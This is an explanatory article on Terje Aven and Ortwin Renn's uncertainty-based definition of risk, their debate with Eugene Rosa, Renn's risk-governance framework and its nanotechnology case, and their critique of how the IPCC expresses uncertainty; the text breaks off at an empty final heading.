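# Terje Aven and Ortwin Renn on defining, describing and governing risk

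## How do Aven and Renn define risk?

Researchers in engineering, medicine, economics and public policy have never settled on one definition of risk. Many define it as the probability of some harm combined with the size of the harm. In 2009, Terje Aven and Ortwin Renn proposed defining risk instead as uncertainty about the consequences of an activity, together with the severity of those consequences for something people value. Under their definition, probability is one tool for describing a risk, and a risk can exist even if nobody has assigned any probabilities.

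Aven is a Norwegian risk analyst at the University of Stavanger who earlier worked in industry, where he calculated production losses and the reliability of technical systems. Renn is a German sociologist who directed a sustainability institute in Potsdam and was also an adjunct professor at Stavanger. Regulatory Frontlines' *Brief book review* (2019), which reviews their 2010 book on risk management and governance, counts both among the leading theorists of risk. In 2015 they criticised the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) for its treatment of uncertainty.

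### Risk as probability and harm

Aven, in *On how to conceptualise and describe risk*, lists eleven definitions of risk, five of which rest on probability. The most influential in engineering came from Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick, who in 1981 described risk as a set of triplets: a scenario, its probability and its consequence. A simpler definition reduces the triplets to one number, the expected loss. The analyst multiplies each consequence c by its probability p and adds up the results:

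expected loss = p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + … + pₙcₙ

Probability times severity remains the standard account of risk according to *Three conceptions of risk* (2023), a philosophical paper on rival definitions.

Expected loss puts every risk on one scale, so anyone can compare a chemical plant with a bridge, but it discards information. An expected loss of 0.01 deaths may stand for a 1% probability of one death or a one-in-100-million probability of a million deaths. Aven's own examples are nuclear accidents and terrorism, where the expected number of deaths can be tiny even though an extreme event could kill millions. He argues that the extreme event needs separate attention.

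A defender of probability can stop multiplying probability by consequence and keep the triplets, which preserve the whole spread of outcomes. Aven's remaining objection is about what the p in the triplet means.

The probability may be a frequency probability, which is the share of cases in which an event would occur if the situation were repeated endlessly. Aven (2010), in *A conceptual framework for risk assessment and risk management*, gives the example of a drawing pin. The frequency probability of "pin up" is the fraction of throws that would land that way in an endless series under similar conditions. Nobody can observe such a series, so analysts have to estimate the fraction and may get it wrong.

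The probability may instead be knowledge-based, meaning an assessor's degree of belief that an event will occur, given what the assessor knows. Aven explains that an assessor who gives an event a probability of 0.1 is as uncertain about it as about drawing one particular ball at random from an urn of ten. An older interpretation defines the probability as the price at which the assessor would be equally willing to buy or sell a ticket that pays one unit if the event occurs. Aven prefers the urn comparison because a betting price also reflects the assessor's attitude to money. On either interpretation, the probability expresses the assessor's belief and is not an estimate of a true value.

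The difference matters most for one-off events. A terrorist attack on a particular building does not belong to a long series of similar cases, so Aven holds that a frequency probability of such an attack has no meaning. Analysts can still assign a knowledge-based probability, but its worth depends on the background knowledge behind it, meaning the data, models and assumptions used.

Sometimes that knowledge is very poor. Under deep uncertainty, experts do not know or cannot agree on the right model, the probabilities or how to value the outcomes. Aven gives practical criteria for rating uncertainty, taken from a method he had published with a colleague in 2009. An analyst should rate the uncertainty about a factor as high if the assumptions are strong simplifications, if data are missing or unreliable, if experts disagree, or if nobody understands the phenomenon well. Any one of these is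 enough, provided that a change in the factor would change the expected harm.

There is still a practical reason to use numbers. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* points out that people cannot keep every unsettled question open at once, so they reduce their uncertainty to probabilities to grasp a complex situation at all. Aven and Renn accept this as a way of describing risk, but they wanted a definition that does not depend on probabilities.

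### The argument of the 2009 paper

Aven and Renn (2009), in *On risk defined as an event where the outcome is uncertain*, started from two social science definitions of risk that did not use probability. In *Metatheoretical foundations for post-normal risk*, the American sociologist Eugene Rosa (1998) defined risk as a situation or event in which something of human value is at stake and the outcome is uncertain. Renn, in a 2005 white paper for the International Risk Governance Council in Geneva, had called risk an uncertain consequence of an event or activity for something people value. The joint paper therefore partly revised Renn's earlier view.

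Both wordings make risk a feature of the world that does not depend on what anyone knows or perceives, and Aven and Renn judged both a sound foundation for research. But they objected that neither wording fits everyday use, because people who manage risks constantly call them high or low and compare them. If a risk is an event, such as a fire, it makes no sense to call it high or low, since the fire either happens or does not. Nor can anyone say that the risk at one plant exceeds the risk at another. The same problem arises if a risk is a consequence, such as the deaths that the fire causes.

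They therefore reworded the definitions so that risk refers to "uncertainty about and severity of the consequences" of an activity for something that people value. Severity means the intensity, size, extent or scope of the consequences, and the things of value include lives, the environment and money. The uncertainty is about what will happen, and severity only characterises those consequences.

In the same year, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defined risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, also without referring to probability. Aven found this definition imprecise. He agreed that risk involves uncertainty but doubted that it is the effect of uncertainty, and he asked whether someone without defined objectives would then face no risk. His and Renn's definition avoids this problem because people can value something without having set an objective for it.

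### Aven's notation

Aven had already been working on the same idea alone. In publications from 2007 onwards he wrote risk as (A, C, U), and he later treated the joint definition as a rephrasing of that formula. The notation is his, as are the examples below, which come from his own papers and not from the joint one. The letters stand for the following:

- A: the events that might start the trouble, such as a gas leak
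- C: the consequences of those events
- U: the uncertainty about both (will A occur, and what will C be?)
- P: the knowledge-based probabilities that an assessor assigns
- K: the background knowledge on which U and P rest

Aven distinguishes the concept of risk from its description. The concept is (A, C, U), which stands for events, their consequences and the uncertainty about both. The description, (A, C, U, P, K), adds probabilities and the background knowledge they are based on. A driver faces the risk of a crash even if nobody has estimated its probability, but the description exists only once somebody assesses the trip. Aven keeps U in the description alongside P because he does not believe that probabilities capture all of the uncertainty.

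Road deaths show why the concept needs C as well as U. A British government report of 2002 defined risk as uncertainty of outcome. But the number of people who die on a country's roads varies little from year to year, so the uncertainty about next year's total is small (though any single driver's fate is far less predictable). By that definition the risk would also be small, although traffic may kill many thousands a year. A definition can avoid this result only by including the severity of the outcome.

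Aven uses the example of divers to show that a probability doesn't reveal how much knowledge supports it. Suppose an analyst in the 1970s had to assign a probability that a diver on offshore petroleum projects would develop health problems from the work over the next 30 years. There was no strong evidence of harm, so the analyst might have chosen 1%. Many divers later suffered severe health problems. Someone who saw only the 1% could not have known that the effects of the work were poorly understood, because decades of good medical records might have produced the same figure. Aven's scheme requires the analyst to report the state of knowledge too. In a University of Stavanger podcast (2025), Aven suggests that an analyst might call the scenario unlikely, with a probability judged to be below 1%, but add that the evidence is relatively weak and list the assumptions that are open to question.

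This case is a strong argument for reporting background knowledge along with a probability. A believer in probability could reply that an analyst who knew so little should have assigned more than the 1% Aven supposes, so that the number reflected the ignorance. But readers couldn't tell from the number alone whether a 10% came from ignorance or from good records. The case is a weaker argument for taking probability out of the definition of risk. For that, Aven relies on a separate point, that people who drive cars or run businesses face risks before anyone introduces a probability.

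He works through a fuller case with actual arithmetic, a plant for liquefied natural gas near Stavanger. For illustration he puts the probability of a gas release at 0.005. The gas may ignite at once, with probability 0.3, and then no neighbour dies. Failing that, it may ignite later, with probability 0.2, and cause either a fire that kills five people (0.4) or an explosion that kills ten (0.6). Multiplying along the branches gives:

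- five deaths: 0.005 × 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.00028
- ten deaths: 0.005 × 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.00042

These results belong to P. K contains all the assumptions behind the multiplication: the branches, the number of people exposed and the share of them who would die.

Such assumptions strongly affected the real assessments of the plant. The analysts assumed that if a passing ship struck a gas tanker at the quay, the collision would ignite the escaping gas immediately, so they had no reason to study how a gas cloud might drift over the neighbourhood. Another risk researcher, Vinnem, found it hard to see how such a cold, heavy gas could ignite that way. After the engineering work had added detail, the estimated frequency of accidents with at least 100 deaths was 56 times as high in an updated study as in the first assessment. Yet the operator had declared the risk acceptable based on the calculated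 probabilities, and the word "uncertainty" did not appear in the main report.

Norway's oil and gas industry has since adopted a short form of the definition, in which risk is consequences and uncertainty. Aven says in the podcast that one risk manager in the industry still saw this as another way of describing probability multiplied by consequence. Aven thinks the manager missed the difference and could overlook whatever expected values leave out, but he concedes that the manager may still handle risks well in practice. The anecdote doesn't show whether the new wording has led to better decisions anywhere.

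### The dispute with Eugene Rosa

Rosa (2010) rejected the revision in *The logical status of risk*, arguing that risk is a state of the world, independent of anyone who perceives it. He wanted to keep ontology, the theory of what exists, separate from epistemology, the theory of what people can know, and he argued that a definition that fuses them contradicts itself. Merkelsen (2011), in the doctoral thesis *The Expert-lay Controversy in Risk Research and Management*, quotes his verdict that risk so defined is "both fish and fowl". Rosa illustrated his own view with a couple standing under a boulder that may or may not fall from its ledge. He held that the risk exists whether or not anyone has noticed the boulder, and that the uncertainty is also a feature of the world. He also objected to the words "severity" and "consequences" because he thought they brought in a subjective element.

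Aven and Renn (2010), in *Response to Professor Eugene Rosa's viewpoint to our paper*, objected that Rosa had misdescribed their article. They called his definition one possible way of looking at risk and his separation of ontology from epistemology attractive, but said that it led to difficulties that theirs avoids. They did not deny that their definition mixes the two. Uncertainty "must be someone's uncertainty", they wrote, and they presented their definition as a bridge between the state of the world and the fact that people do not know the future. If the couple have not noticed the boulder, the uncertainty can be that of a better-informed onlooker.

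Rosa's charge of contradiction seems too strong, because many sound concepts combine a fact with somebody's knowledge of it. A secret, for example, is a fact that some people know and others do not. But Rosa's complaint does expose an ambiguity in how Aven and Renn use "uncertainty". Sometimes they mean a particular person's uncertainty, and sometimes a condition everyone shares because nobody knows the future. If they mean a particular person's uncertainty, the risk from the boulder could differ between two observers who know different things.

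A year later, in the same journal, Merkelsen (2011) criticised both sides in *The constitutive element of probabilistic agency in risk*. He tested their views against ordinary English, since both had appealed to it. Rosa had relied on dictionaries that treat "risk" and "danger" as near-synonyms, but Merkelsen showed that people use the words differently. The couple under the boulder can "take a risk" but cannot "take a danger", and the boulder is "dangerous" but not "risky". He concluded that risk involves somebody who acts and tries to control an uncertain situation. This conclusion also counted against Aven and Renn's definition. Merkelsen argued that people control uncertainty by turning it into probabilities, so a definition true to common usage should include probability, and the concept of risk cannot be separated from its measurement.

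Merkelsen's evidence works better against Rosa than against Aven and Renn. A few contrasting sentences can show that two words are not synonyms, but not that a technical term must include probability. English speakers also say that there is a risk of the boulder falling, even when no decision-maker is involved. Merkelsen notes that these distinctions may differ in other languages.

Solberg and Njå's view is the furthest from Rosa's. In *Reflections on the ontological status of risk* (2012), they argued that only possible future states of affairs exist, that people may or may not interpret these as involving risk, and that all claims about risk are therefore subjective.

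By then the original opponents were working together. Aven, Renn and Rosa published *On the ontological status of the concept of risk* in *Safety Science* in 2011. Renn and Rosa also wrote a book with the sociologist Aaron McCright, *The Risk Society Revisited* (2013), published after Rosa died in February of that year. In a classification from this period, Aven grouped Rosa's definition with the one he shares with Renn, among concepts of risk that do not depend on a model or on anyone's probabilities.

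### Does the new definition rank risks?

Aven and Renn faulted the event definition because nobody can call an event high or low. Their own definition only partly solves this problem. In his 2010 paper, Aven explains that calling a system vulnerable means somebody considers its vulnerability high. In the podcast, he says that in Rosa's view the size of a risk comes from an assessment. The same must be true of (A, C, U), because U stands for the open questions of whether A will occur and what C will be, and these have no size until an assessor supplies P and K.

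Rosa could use the same remedy. Aven notes that Rosa also describes risks by events, consequences and uncertainties, with probability as a tool. Either side can use such a description to compare one plant with another. The two sides still differ, but largely in vocabulary. Aven comes close to granting this when he says he prefers (A, C, U) because the alternative would force people to revamp the common terminology of risk.

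The new definition still has the advantage that severity and uncertainty come in degrees, unlike events, so "high risk" at least has something to refer to. But it gives no rule for combining the two. Suppose two activities might each kill ten people, one with a probability of 99% and the other with a probability of 50%. The outcome of the second is more uncertain, yet almost everyone would call the first the greater risk, so more uncertainty cannot simply mean more risk. The ranking here depends on likelihood, which Aven and Renn include only in the description of risk, not in its definition.

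Even a full description of two risks may not show which is greater. Suppose an assessor puts the probability of a fatal leak at 1% for a plant with a long operating record and at 0.5%, on weak evidence, for a plant of new design, with equal numbers of people exposed. Expected loss ranks the older plant as the greater risk. The description (A, C, U, P, K) contains no formula for weighing probability against the quality of the evidence, or deaths against a polluted coast. Aven does not want one, because it would build a decision-maker's preferences into the concept of risk. He argues that the numbers chosen to represent those preferences would be largely arbitrary and that some decision-makers would be reluctant to state their preferences. He also holds that an assessment should inform a decision without dictating it. Whoever chooses between the two plants must still decide how far to trust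 the 0.5%.

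## How should the way a risk is governed depend on what is known about it?

A regulator who has a definition of risk must still decide how far to trust the 0.5% for the new plant and who should have a say in the choice. Aven and Renn took up these questions in a textbook, *Risk Management and Governance* (2010). After three chapters on what risk is and how different disciplines view it, the book follows, stage by stage, the framework Renn wrote in 2005 for the International Risk Governance Council (IRGC). *White Paper on Risk Governance* (Renn, 2008), a reprint of the 2005 text, uses "risk governance" for all the actors, rules and processes through which a society gathers information about a risk, discusses it and decides what to do. The actors include companies, scientists and campaign groups as well as governments.

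Aven wants assessors to report how much background knowledge supports a probability, and Renn's framework bases the choice of procedure on the state of that knowledge. A regulator can handle a well-understood risk by routine, but a poorly understood one calls for caution and a disputed one for public debate. The book also broadens what an assessment should cover. Regulatory Frontlines quotes its conclusion that numerical probabilities capture only a limited part of what people might value.

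### From framing to management

The framework has four stages, with communication throughout. Renn presents the stages in a fixed order but expects people to return to earlier ones, and managers may have to act in a crisis before anyone has assessed the risk.

**Pre-assessment** starts from early signs of trouble and the differing views of those involved. In Renn's example, consumers may see artificial food additives as the danger, while the food industry worries about germs that multiply when customers store food badly. The parties have to agree on what the problem is. Pre-assessment also includes watching for warnings, screening the risk and provisionally classifying it to decide how to handle it, and settling the scientific conventions for studying it, such as how to extrapolate from animals to humans.

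**Appraisal** consists of two studies. In the risk assessment, natural and technical scientists identify the hazard, work out who or what is exposed to it, and estimate the likelihood and severity of the harm. In the concern assessment, social scientists use surveys, focus groups and economic models to find out what people associate with the risk and how they might react. Renn lets any group raise a concern, but he leaves it mainly to people with systematic knowledge to judge whether the hazard really causes the feared effect.

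**Characterisation and evaluation** uses both studies to judge whether a risk is acceptable, tolerable or intolerable. A risk is acceptable if it is so low that nobody needs to reduce it further. It is tolerable if the activity is worth pursuing but reasonable efforts are needed to reduce the risk. Otherwise it is intolerable. Characterisation provides the evidence, while evaluation brings in values and considers the activity's benefits and possible substitutes. Renn separates the two because evidence alone can't settle what a society should tolerate. For instance, the statistics on bicycle helmets are fairly clear, yet some countries require helmets and others leave the choice to cyclists.

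**Management** begins with the judgement and the material behind it, as Aven and Renn also say in the book's chapter *Risk Management* (2010). Managers can avoid a risk, reduce it, transfer it (for example to an insurer) or knowingly retain it. They compare the options on criteria such as effectiveness, cost, side effects and fairness, then choose, implement and monitor. This produces a set of measures and, later, evidence of how well they work, which may lead those involved to return to an earlier stage.

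Renn argues for communication throughout the governance process partly because earlier approaches failed. Experts once told people that if they accepted one voluntary activity, they should accept any other that caused fewer deaths. People rejected this argument because they cared about the circumstances in which they took a risk. Later persuasion campaigns changed some personal habits but did not convince most people that the authorities were managing technological risks properly. Renn therefore wants an exchange in which risk managers learn as well as the public.

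### Four classes of risk

Renn classifies risks by the state of knowledge about them rather than by how dangerous they are. Car accidents are a "simple" risk, even though they kill many people, because their causes are obvious and nobody disputes that they are bad. The table uses the terms from Renn's white paper for the classes and strategies. A later restatement, *Governance Requirements for Complex Risks*, calls the simple class "linear".

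| Class | Main difficulty | Strategy | Who takes part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Little: causes and values are clear | Routine-based | Agency staff, directly affected groups, enforcement personnel |
| Complex | Many interacting causes, or long delays before effects appear | Risk-informed; robustness-focused | Also experts from different scientific camps |
| Uncertain | Large gaps in knowledge of the harm or its probability | Precaution-based; resilience-focused | Policymakers, scientists and the main stakeholder groups |
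| Ambiguous | Legitimate disagreement over what the evidence means or which values should decide | Discourse-based | Also the wider public |

For simple risks, regulators weigh costs against benefits and use familiar tools such as technical standards and labels. For complex risks, such as failures in a large power grid, experts need to sort out competing claims about cause and effect. Meanwhile, managers can make the threatened system more robust by adding backup safety devices or setting exposure limits with a wide margin. Renn puts the usual margin at a factor of 10 to 100 for workers and 100 to 1,000 for the public.

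Robustness protects against known threats, while resilience is the capacity to withstand surprises. When uncertainty is high, Renn recommends combining resilience with precaution. A society can build resilience by keeping several ways of getting the same benefit. As a precaution, developers should proceed in small steps, contain the activity and keep it reversible, so that they can stop if harm appears. The parties then discuss how much uncertainty they will accept in exchange for a given benefit.

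Ambiguity comes in two forms. What Renn calls interpretative ambiguity is disagreement about what a finding means. For example, scientists may agree that electromagnetic radiation intensifies activity in the brain but disagree about whether the effect is harmful. Normative ambiguity is disagreement about what is tolerable. In surveys on genetically modified food, people asked whether rich countries needed it at all and whether it was right to tamper with nature. A toxicologist cannot answer either question, so Renn proposes citizen panels, consensus conferences and similar forums.

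Most risks combine several of these difficulties. *Governance Requirements for Complex Risks* describes nuclear energy as highly complex and highly ambiguous, with relatively little uncertainty. *Risk Analysis Foundations* (Aven, Andersen and colleagues, 2015), a discussion paper that Renn co-wrote, reduces the strategies to three (risk-informed, precautionary and discursive) and says that most cases need a mixture. The classes are therefore more useful for identifying what is difficult about a risk than for assigning it to a single class.

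### What numbers can contribute

It is hard to base decisions about terrorism on calculated probabilities. In *The Role of Quantitative Risk Assessments for Characterizing Risk and Uncertainty*, Aven and Renn (2009) used terrorism as their main example of a risk with large potential consequences, large uncertainties and disputed values. They recommended an assessment that goes beyond probabilities and expected values to include scenarios and a qualitative account of the uncertainties.

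According to Renn's white paper, the usual methods of calculating probabilities depend on experiments or on the past record of the same or a similar source of risk. But people change their behaviour, sometimes unpredictably. An attacker who learns of a new barrier may choose another target, so the record of past attacks is a poor guide to the next one.

Numbers can still show what a decision depends on. Suppose barriers at a station would cost 1 million euros a year and prevent a loss of 500 million if an attack came. On expected loss alone, they pay for themselves only if the annual probability of an attack is above 1 in 500. If experts' estimates range from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, the calculation cannot settle the decision, but it shows that the experts' important disagreement is over whether the probability is above 1 in 500. If all their estimates were above that threshold, the decision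 would not have to wait for them to agree.

Aven and colleagues add that managers must look beyond the result of an assessment, because an assessment usually leaves out some of what a decision-maker cares about. They also describe the common rule that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which combines calculation with caution. Under this rule, a company must adopt a safety measure unless it can show that the costs are grossly disproportionate to the benefits. The company still has to estimate both, but doubt about the figures counts in favour of the measure.

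### Nanotechnology

The book's *Case Study 1* (2010) applies the four stages to nanotechnology, the engineering of materials and devices roughly 1 to 100 nanometres in size. At that scale a substance can behave quite differently from the way it does in bulk. Renn had already worked on the case for IRGC with Mike Roco of the US National Science Foundation in 2006, when most of the products were still only expected. Roco and Renn's *Nanotechnology Risk Governance* (2018) summarises that work.

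Their pre-assessment began by splitting the subject. Fear of one application could spread to every other product with the label "nanotechnology", even where the risks had little in common. Roco and Renn therefore distinguished four generations of products and put them into two frames:

- Frame 1 holds the first generation, passive nanostructures such as coatings and reinforced materials. They classed these risks as complex.
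- Frame 2 holds active nanostructures such as targeted drugs, then whole nanosystems, and finally molecular devices built by design. They classed all of these as uncertain and the last two generations as ambiguous too.

The appraisal for Frame 1 focused mainly on risk assessment, since products were reaching the market faster than assessors could study them. Studies had found that large doses of nanostructures could inflame cells and organs even when the material itself was not toxic, and that some particles could travel along nerves into the brain. Researchers still needed to learn how much people would swallow, inhale or absorb through the skin. There was less to measure for Frame 2, so the appraisal focused mainly on concerns such as devices that control the brain, or tiny military surveillance aircraft on general sale. Surveys suggested that people worried more about human misuse and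 unexpected breakthroughs than about any particular product.

Roco and Renn based their strategies on the classes. They wanted managers to be able to correct their approach as knowledge grew, and for the last two generations they called for methods of resolving conflict between stakeholder groups. The split is useful in practice because a regulator can test a coating for toxicity without first deciding whether people should enhance their brains.

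But Frame 1's label, complexity, is questionable. Roco and Renn say that there was only a limited understanding of the health and environmental risks of nanomaterials, and by Renn's definitions such a gap looks like uncertainty at least as much as complexity. The label matters because a complex risk calls for better science and safety margins, while an uncertain one calls for containment and small, reversible steps.

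### Objections and replies

As the nanotechnology case illustrates, sorting risks by the state of knowledge requires already knowing a good deal about them. Smoking appears as a simple risk in *Governance Requirements for Complex Risks* and as a case of normative ambiguity in Renn's white paper. The class assigned to a risk also determines who takes part in governing it, so a company and its critics have reason to argue for different classes.

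Renn proposes that a screening board of assessors, risk managers and key stakeholders classify each risk and reclassify it as they learn more. If they cannot agree, he suggests monitoring the risk and using measures that can be undone. He also reports a criticism by the risk researcher Marjolein van Asselt that the scheme ties each class too rigidly to one form of discussion, and he answers that it describes ideal cases and is not a strict recipe. These replies allow the classification to be corrected, but it still depends on judgement. The board's first choice matters a great deal because it determines which studies come next and who can take part in challenging them.

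Too much precaution can stall useful innovations, as Renn acknowledges, and a substitute for a hazardous product may bring new risks. He proposes letting the affected parties negotiate how much extra safety they are willing to pay for. This is reasonable when the people who would gain and lose can take part, but future patients who would have benefited from an abandoned drug cannot. Proceeding in small steps also protects people only if harm shows up early. The divers Aven discusses developed health problems over decades, and a cautious trial lasting a few years might have found nothing.

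Participation does not guarantee agreement either. Renn concedes that the more interests and values a process includes, the harder it is to reach a joint conclusion, and that some participants may walk out or even gain from the process collapsing. His most encouraging example is a round table in the Swiss canton of Basle, where industry, officials, environmentalists and neighbours tried to draw the lines between acceptable, tolerable and intolerable risks. They agreed on lines for a limited period only, on the understanding that standards would tighten as better safety measures became available.

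Basle is good evidence that opponents can agree on a threshold when they may revisit it later. It is weaker evidence that agreement is possible in disputes like the one over genetically modified food, where some people would not accept any threshold because they reject the activity itself. In such cases Renn hopes at least for mutual tolerance, or for a procedure that the losing side regards as legitimate, but he does not promise consensus. Somebody with political authority may still have to decide.

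### Interconnected risks

Sorting risks one at a time becomes harder when each depends on the others. Renn's white paper already dealt with this problem, citing the North American blackout of August 2003, which began in Ohio and did its worst damage hundreds of miles away. An airline's security likewise depends on security at other airlines and airports, and if theirs is lax, the airline has less reason to spend money on its own. Renn suggested combining government standards with independent inspections and insurance.

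Twenty years later, Renn considered the traditional approach insufficient. In *New Challenges for Risk Governance* (2025), he describes the pandemic, climate-related disasters, wars, food crises and inflation as crises that amplify one another, which risk researchers call a polycrisis. He proposes a systemic-risk framework for understanding and governing such combinations. According to Crisis Response, which reports on related work by Renn, the main change in assessment is that analysts should trace how risks depend on one another and how failures cascade, instead of studying each risk in isolation.

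The revision also affects how far assessors can rely on public concern. In an earlier article, *New challenges for risk analysis*, Renn observed that systemic risks often have tipping points and receive less public attention than they deserve. A survey of public concerns could then miss some of the most serious risks, so assessors would have to look for them even where nobody has complained.

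## What did they find wrong with the IPCC's treatment of uncertainty?

Climate change is among the largest systemic risks, and the main international authority on it is the IPCC, a United Nations body founded in 1988. Researchers write its reports by reviewing the published literature and judging how certain each finding is. Representatives of 195 governments then negotiate the summary for policymakers line by line. Because dozens of teams write the chapters, the IPCC has issued shared guidance on how to express uncertainty.

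In *An Evaluation of the Treatment of Risk and Uncertainties in the IPCC* (2015), Aven and Renn reviewed the IPCC's Fifth Assessment Report, published in 2013 and 2014, and particularly the guidance note for its authors. They acknowledged the effort behind the work but concluded that it lacked a convincing conceptual foundation, because the IPCC defined risk too narrowly and its reports were imprecise about their concepts and methods.

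### The 2010 guidance note

Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) told authors to use two scales in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*. Confidence is a verbal rating of the validity of a finding, while likelihood expresses a probability in words.

To rate confidence, a team of authors first judges whether the evidence is limited, medium or robust, considering its type, amount, quality and consistency. It also judges whether agreement is low, medium or high. The team then uses both judgements to choose one of five levels of confidence, from very low to very high. Stronger evidence and wider agreement raise confidence, but there is no formula, and two teams may choose different levels for the same combination. If evidence is limited and agreement is low, the team should report only those two judgements.

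The likelihood scale has fixed ranges:

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so an outcome with a probability of 95% is both "likely" and "very likely". Mastrandrea and colleagues warned authors not to use "about as likely as not" when they don't know.

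The scale a team uses depends on how much scientists know about a variable. If they poorly understand the processes behind it, the team reports only evidence and agreement. If they know whether the variable will rise or fall, or its order of magnitude, the team also gives a level of confidence where it can. If they can defend a probability, the team states a likelihood. The team should then have high or very high confidence, but it doesn't have to state the level. A "very likely" on its own therefore implies good evidence, but only to readers who know this rule.

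Teams must also write a "traceable account" of the evidence and reasoning behind each key finding, which is close to the background knowledge that Aven wants in a description of risk. Mastrandrea and colleagues suggested that team members write down their own judgements before discussing them, to keep the group from converging too early on one view.

### Climate sensitivity

The IPCC's 2013 report on the physical science used both scales for equilibrium climate sensitivity, which is the eventual rise in global surface temperature after a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Its authors made three statements about the size of the rise:

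- Between 1.5 and 4.5 °C: likely (66–100%), with high confidence
- Below 1 °C: extremely unlikely (0–5%, an extra term that the guidance allowed), with high confidence
- Above 6 °C: very unlikely (0–10%), with medium confidence

The IPCC tells someone planning for the worst case that the chance of a rise above 6 °C is no more than one in ten, and that the evidence for this figure is weaker than for the others. A likelihood alone could not convey how strong the evidence is. The IPCC's reports of 1990, 1995 and 2001 also gave a range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C, although far less research supported it then.

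The confidence levels, however, are hard to reconcile with the probabilities. If the probability of a rise between 1.5 and 4.5 °C is at least 66%, the probability of a rise above 6 °C is at most about a third. This limit follows from a high-confidence statement, yet the IPCC had only medium confidence in its statement about rises above 6 °C. Conversely, "very unlikely above 6 °C" means the same as "very likely 6 °C or below". The IPCC therefore assigned medium confidence to a statement about mostly low and middling values, for which it reported high confidence elsewhere.

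Whether these statements conflict depends on whether the confidence is in the temperature range itself or in the probability the authors assigned to it. Mastrandrea and colleagues wrote of confidence in "a finding", which could mean either.

### The definition of risk

Mastrandrea and colleagues wrote in passing that "risk is a function of probability and consequence". Aven and Renn objected that this is too narrow, because under their own definition a risk exists whether or not anyone can assign it a probability.

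The difference matters when scientists cannot assign a probability. If they understood the possible collapse of an ice sheet too poorly to do so, for example, a function of probability and consequence would lack one of its inputs, although people living on the coast would still face a risk. An author who took the definition literally might leave the collapse out of a discussion of risk.

But Mastrandrea and colleagues made the remark while urging authors to report improbable outcomes with large effects, and they asked for a qualitative assessment where a numerical one was not possible. The objection is therefore a good one against the definition, but it applies less to the advice that authors received.

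### Is confidence a probability?

The charge of imprecision is easiest to see in how the IPCC relates confidence to probability. A knowledge-based probability is a degree of belief, and a team with high confidence in a finding presumably believes it strongly. Yet Mastrandrea and colleagues told authors that confidence "should not be interpreted probabilistically". Janzwood (2020), in *Confident, likely, or both*, credits Aven and Renn with asking why a team could not put a number on its confidence. The guidance for the Fourth Assessment had attached numbers to the confidence levels, such as "about 8 out of 10 chance".

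A defender of the 2010 guidance can answer that confidence describes the evidence for a claim, not the claim's probability. Confidence would then be much the same as what Aven calls strength of knowledge, and the guidance would be right to separate it from probability, since the 1% in the divers' case could have rested on good records or almost none.

This reading is coherent, but the wording of the scale also allows another. An author who reports low confidence that storms will become more frequent may think an increase is unlikely, or may have too little evidence to tell. A coastal town could make quite different decisions depending on which meaning it took.

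The likelihood scale is similarly unclear. Authors may base a likelihood on statistics, climate models or expert judgement, but the guidance leaves open whether the resulting number is a frequency probability or a degree of belief. The number can hardly be a frequency for climate sensitivity, because the planet has a single value that scientists are trying to estimate.

Aven and Renn suggested several improvements to later reports. Aven returned to the subject alone in *Climate change risk* (2020), where he argued that the IPCC and others tie risk too closely to expected values and fail to integrate probabilities with judgements of the knowledge behind them. He recommended combining precise or imprecise probabilities (ranges such as 10–50%) with a judgement of the strength of that knowledge. He also wanted scientists to scrutinise the knowledge for potential surprises.

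The complaint about expected values does not fit the 2010 guidance well, since Mastrandrea and colleagues wanted authors to describe the extremes of a distribution, which an expected value does not show. Aven's other complaint is stronger. A team that follows the guidance will often state no probability when confidence is medium or low, so readers learn how good the evidence is but not how likely the outcome is. Aven's proposal would give them a wide range of probabilities and a warning that it rests on weak knowledge.

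### How authors use the scales

Janzwood examined how the guidance worked in three IPCC special reports, on 1.5 °C of warming (2018), on land (2019) and on the ocean and frozen regions (2019). Janzwood counted uncertainty terms in the chapters, their executive summaries and the summaries for policymakers, and held 14 interviews with lead authors from four chapters of the 2019 reports and with IPCC officials who trained and supported authors.

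Uncertainty terms had become much more common in the IPCC's summaries for policymakers. They averaged 4.3 per page in the summaries of the Fourth Assessment, published in 2007, and 11.0 and 10.8 in those of the two 2019 reports. Nearly all the terms in the 2019 summaries were levels of confidence.

Statements of low certainty were fairly common in the chapters but almost absent from the summaries. Authors explained that space was short and that governments might ask why they were being told things the authors had low confidence in. The omission is understandable in a document meant to support policy, but it leaves policymakers with little of the information Aven most wants them to have, since a poorly understood outcome could matter more than a well-established one if its consequences were severe enough.

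The interviews revealed two conflicting readings of the scales. The 2019 ocean report, for example, stated that the extent of Arctic sea ice had "very likely" decreased for every month of the year since 1979. Some people take this to mean that the report's authors are 90–100% sure of the decline. On that view, "very likely" and "very high confidence" both express how sure the authors are, and they choose between the terms according to whether their evidence is numerical. Others take 90–100% to be the output of a particular analysis, which the authors must still decide how far to trust. Most interviewees leaned towards this second view, but one explicitly treated the two scales as expressing similar levels of trust.

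The disagreement affected what authors wrote. One team had numerical projections for glaciers but reported them with "medium confidence" because the models were relatively simple. A member of the team admitted they had not done this consistently and weren't sure whether they always should.

These interviews are good evidence for Aven and Renn's charge of imprecision, because people who had used the scales disagreed about their meaning. The sample was small, though, and only two interviewees had worked on the IPCC's physical science reports, which use likelihood terms most. Nearly all the interviewees thought the system reasonably effective, and they blamed much of the inconsistency on deadlines and poor training, which a clearer theory of probability would not fix. Janzwood recommended telling IPCC authors explicitly that a likelihood is the result of an analysis, and asking them to state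 their confidence in the finding separately.

The formal system may matter less to IPCC authors than its critics suppose. Lidskog (2025) also interviewed IPCC experts for *From climate facts to climate risks* and found that they seldom referred to the official view of risk and uncertainty. The official view seemed to help them manage disagreements between research traditions, judging from the little they said about it.

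### A model that joins the two scales

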